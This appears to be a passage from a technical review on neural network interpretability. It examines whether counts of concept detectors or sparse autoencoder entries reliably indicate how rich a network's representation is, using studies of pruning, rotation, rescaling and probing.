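Changing a network's size can also change the number of unique detectors without much effect on accuracy. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and averaged its activations over positions before the final classification. The new network was about 0.5 percentage points less accurate at recognising places than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. They suggest that either AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or separating more would not help with the task.

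This is weaker evidence than the rotation because the upper layers changed along with the width, so width may not account for the whole increase. Equal accuracy at one task also does not mean equal richness, since the wider network may make distinctions that recognising places does not require.

Pruning removes weights from a network. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of a ResNet-50's remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They counted concept detectors among the 2,048 units in its final group of layers. In all three runs, accuracy and the number of concepts held steady until about 17 per cent of the weights remained, and then both declined. When 11 per cent remained, nearly 80 per cent of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70 per cent of those detected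 the same one as before.

A network with a sixth of the parameters can have as many detectable concepts as the original. But the pruned network kept all its units, so it had just as many chances to match a concept. Removing whole units might give a different result. The study also offers some support for the inference, because the number of concepts fell when accuracy did, and objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

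Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet and measured how clear its units were, not how many concepts they covered. Their score is high when the images that strongly activate a unit look alike. The score barely correlated with the share of weights removed (0.09). Networks pruned but not retrained still scored high, including some with an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. As they point out, a network that mainly distinguished colours could have easily understood units and still classify almost at random. Clear units are therefore not evidence of a rich representation. Chance accuracy does not prove that the representation is poor either, because pruning may have damaged only the last steps of the classification.

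### Why dictionaries survive rotation

An obvious reply to the rotation experiment is that newer methods look for directions, not single units. For SAEs, the reply is correct. In the notation of the first section, where activations are a row a, a rotation turns a into aR, with R = Qᵀ. Take any SAE for the original layer and replace E with RᵀE, W with WR and b with bR. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

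u′ = ReLU((aR − bR)RᵀE + c) = ReLU((a − b)E + c) = u

â′ = uWR + bR = âR

Rotating the dictionary along with the layer leaves the coefficients unchanged, and the reconstruction error stays the same because a rotation preserves the length of a − â. Both terms of the training objective therefore keep their values, so every dictionary for the original layer has an equally good counterpart for the rotated one, with the same concepts active on the same images. This holds for any penalty that depends only on the coefficients, as in the general objective in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025). A training run on the rotated layer may still end at a different dictionary, as it may with a new random seed.

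Some dictionary methods, such as CRAFT, lack this protection. CRAFT allows no negative numbers in its matrices, and a rotation can make activations negative, as it did for the car on a road.

### Rescaling a feature

SAEs are still sensitive to scale. Imagine a layer with two independent features on separate units, with variances of 4 and 1, and a dictionary that has room for only one entry. Keeping the first feature leaves an error of 1, and keeping the second leaves an error of 4, so the dictionary keeps the first. Now multiply the second feature by 3 and let the next layer divide it by 3 again. The network computes the same function, but the second feature's variance is 9 and the dictionary keeps it instead:

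| Version of the layer | Variance of feature 1 | Variance of feature 2 | Feature kept | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Rescaled | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4/13 = 31% |

If the first feature is a colour and the second a shape, one version of the network seems to rely on colour and the other on shape. The original version also needs only one entry to get the error below 25 per cent, while the rescaled version needs two, so comparing networks at equal reconstruction error does not remove the problem. Adding entries until the dictionary covers both features does remove it here, but real dictionaries always leave some error, and the weakest features are the most likely to be left out.

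*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how freely networks with two linear layers can vary the scale. Any invertible change to the hidden layer that the next layer undoes gives another perfect solution, so the same function is compatible with almost any hidden representation. In one example, the chosen weights arrange a task's items in the shape of an elephant. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise rules out such solutions.

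The freedom largely disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. In the example, if both layers multiply the second feature by 1, the squared weights add up to 2, compared with 9.1 for 3 and 1/3. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same representation, apart from rotations and reflections. Rotations and reflections do not affect an SAE's objective, so dictionaries for such networks would be comparable. They also show that robustness to noise in the weights limits the freedom, and their simulations suggest that the same principles hold for nonlinear networks. Training that penalises large weights may therefore make arbitrary rescaling less likely, but the proof does not extend to a modern ResNet or transformer.

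### Strong and weak features in trained networks

Trained networks represent features at very different strengths, even when they compute them equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. They learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one for about 5 per cent, according to the follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

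When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Doing better on the hard feature took at least four directions. The order of learning is partly responsible, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

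This is a counterexample to the inference. In the follow-up paper, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, because the easy feature dominated the similarity score. An analyst with a small dictionary could likewise wrongly conclude that the more capable network had only the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues warn that SAEs may neglect weak features because reconstructing strong ones reduces squared error more, but they did not train any SAEs to test this.

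Architecture can change which feature takes up the most variance in a representation. In networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, this was colour in convolutional networks without residual connections and shape in ResNets. A short explanation would make the networks without residual connections look more basic, even though both kinds had learned all three properties. The pattern did not hold for pictures with three objects and simpler labels, where colour and texture took up more variance than shape in both kinds.

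The massive activations described in the previous section are an extreme case of unequal scale. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, the error on the remaining directions fell by 34 per cent with the same number of active entries. In the other models they tested, it fell by only 1 to 5 per cent, so a single dominant direction is rarely the main reason a dictionary fails to capture parts of a representation.

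### Making dictionaries less sensitive to scale

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1. In the example, both variances would then be 1 in both versions of the layer. More generally, if one layer is an invertible linear transformation of another, their whitened activations differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect an SAE's objective. But whitening also gives as much weight to directions that contain only noise as to any others.

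Sarawatula and Klindt tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy of classifying texts from a single SAE entry rose from about 75 to 81 per cent, while explained variance fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. Their version only partly solves the scale problem. It computes the reconstruction error after restoring the original scale, so strong features still count for more.

Another remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that such SAEs need fewer entries to explain the same share of a model's performance. Multiplying a feature by 3 and later dividing it by 3 does not change the output, so it should not affect which entries the SAE learns. This makes the method better suited to finding what a network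 uses but less suited to measuring richness, because training does not reward the SAE for including a feature that the network represents but does not need for its present task.

### Evidence in favour of the inference

Detector counts are somewhat related to usefulness. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions from the activations of each network's last convolutional layer, and found that its accuracy correlated positively with the network's number of unique object detectors. Zhou and colleagues found the same on three further datasets of scenes and objects.

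One exception was action recognition, where a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet did best even though the same architecture trained on Places had more object detectors. Both papers suggest that performance on a new task depends on how well the network's concepts suit the task, as well as on how many concepts it has. Networks trained on Places also did better on scenes, and those trained on ImageNet did better on objects.

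The correlation is also less informative than it looks, because the networks form two clusters, with supervised networks having more detectors and higher accuracy than self-supervised ones. This difference would produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors didn't predict accuracy within either cluster. Layer width may also contribute, since it can raise both the number of detectors and accuracy. A large gap in unique detectors is therefore some evidence of a difference in richness across a varied collection of networks, but weak evidence about any particular pair.

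### Model size and the quality of explanations

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether richer networks have better explanations. It covers 11 ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers, trained on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Five methods produced heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to each decision, and two scores measured how well the heatmaps agreed with regions that people had outlined.

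Model sizes were compared within each of three families, on three datasets, with five methods and two scores, for a total of 90 comparisons. In 48, the sizes did not differ significantly. The largest model had the best score in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small.

These results concern localisation, not concepts. A heatmap that fits the outline of a lung infection does not show how many properties of the infection the network represents, and evidence outside the outline may also be useful for classification. Every task also had only two classes, which may not require a rich representation. The study gives good reason not to assume that a larger model will be easier to explain, but it does not test whether larger models represent more.

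### Measuring richness directly

A measure of richness should not change when the network's function and the information in its layers stay the same. The measures discussed so far differ in this respect:

| Measure | Rotating the layer | Rescaling one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | Changes | Stays the same |
| Best SAE of a given size | Stays the same | Can change |
| CKA | Stays the same | Can change |
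| Linear probe without a penalty on its weights | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Rescaling a unit leaves the number of unique detectors alone because of the percentile threshold.

Linear probes pass both tests, so an analyst can train them for a long list of properties on both networks and count how many they can read from each network on new inputs. The scores need the untrained baseline and the correction for width described earlier. Even in an untrained network, a probe could read Lampinen and colleagues' easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy. A penalty on the probe's weights brings back the scale problem, because a feature a third as strong needs a weight three times as large.

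Probes, like any fixed vocabulary, cover only labelled properties, and they can miss information that later layers could extract. If one unit records whether a person wears a hat and another whether they wear a scarf, no linear probe can detect whether the person wears exactly one of them, but a further layer with ReLU can.

**Transfer to new tasks.** The analyst freezes the network and trains a classifier on its activations for tasks the network was not trained on. The analyst doesn't have to name the concepts, but needs a varied set of tasks because the result depends on which ones are used, as the ResNet-152 example shows.

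A poor result may also reflect weak features rather than missing ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. They would then do badly on a test that requires the hard feature, even though the representation contains it. To find out whether a feature is missing, researchers should train the classifier on a task that only this feature can solve.

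**Removing or changing concepts** tests whether the network uses what it represents. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction of each of two features, one easy and one hard. They could reverse every answer about one feature without affecting the answers about the other, so the network did use the hard feature despite its low variance. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so the size of the shift needed does not measure a feature's importance.

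A concept whose removal has no effect may still be available for other tasks, so removal can underestimate richness. It can also overestimate it. Delisle and Tan examined the 50 SAE entries whose removal did the most damage in four language models where one direction dominates. Removing only the part of each entry that lies outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. That fits the cancellation described in the previous section. The damage does not show that the model uses a concept corresponding to the entry.

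**Linear maps between models.** If a linear map predicts network A's activations from network B's but not the reverse, this suggests, as with RSVC, that B makes all of A's distinctions and more. The test needs no labels, but the analyst should score each concept separately, because an overall score again depends on scale. Suppose B has two features, with variances of 4 and 1, and A has only the first. A then predicts 80 per cent of B's variance. If B's second feature is made three times as strong, its variance rises to 9 and A predicts only 31 per cent, although A still lacks only that feature.

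Linear maps can also fail when two networks compute the same thing by different steps. Both of the following networks work out whether a person wears exactly one of a hat and a scarf:

| Person wears | A: at least one | A: both | B: hat only | B: scarf only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scarf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network A subtracts its second unit from its first, and network B adds its two units. A's layer responds identically to a person wearing only a hat and a person wearing only a scarf, while B's responds identically to a person wearing neither and a person wearing both, so no map of any kind can fully translate either layer into the other. Each network has exclusive concepts in the sense that its layer makes a distinction the other's does not, but the two networks give the same answer for every person. *Representation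 biases* reports a related effect in trained networks, where those that had learned several hard features scored as less similar to one another than to networks that had learned only easy features of the same inputs.
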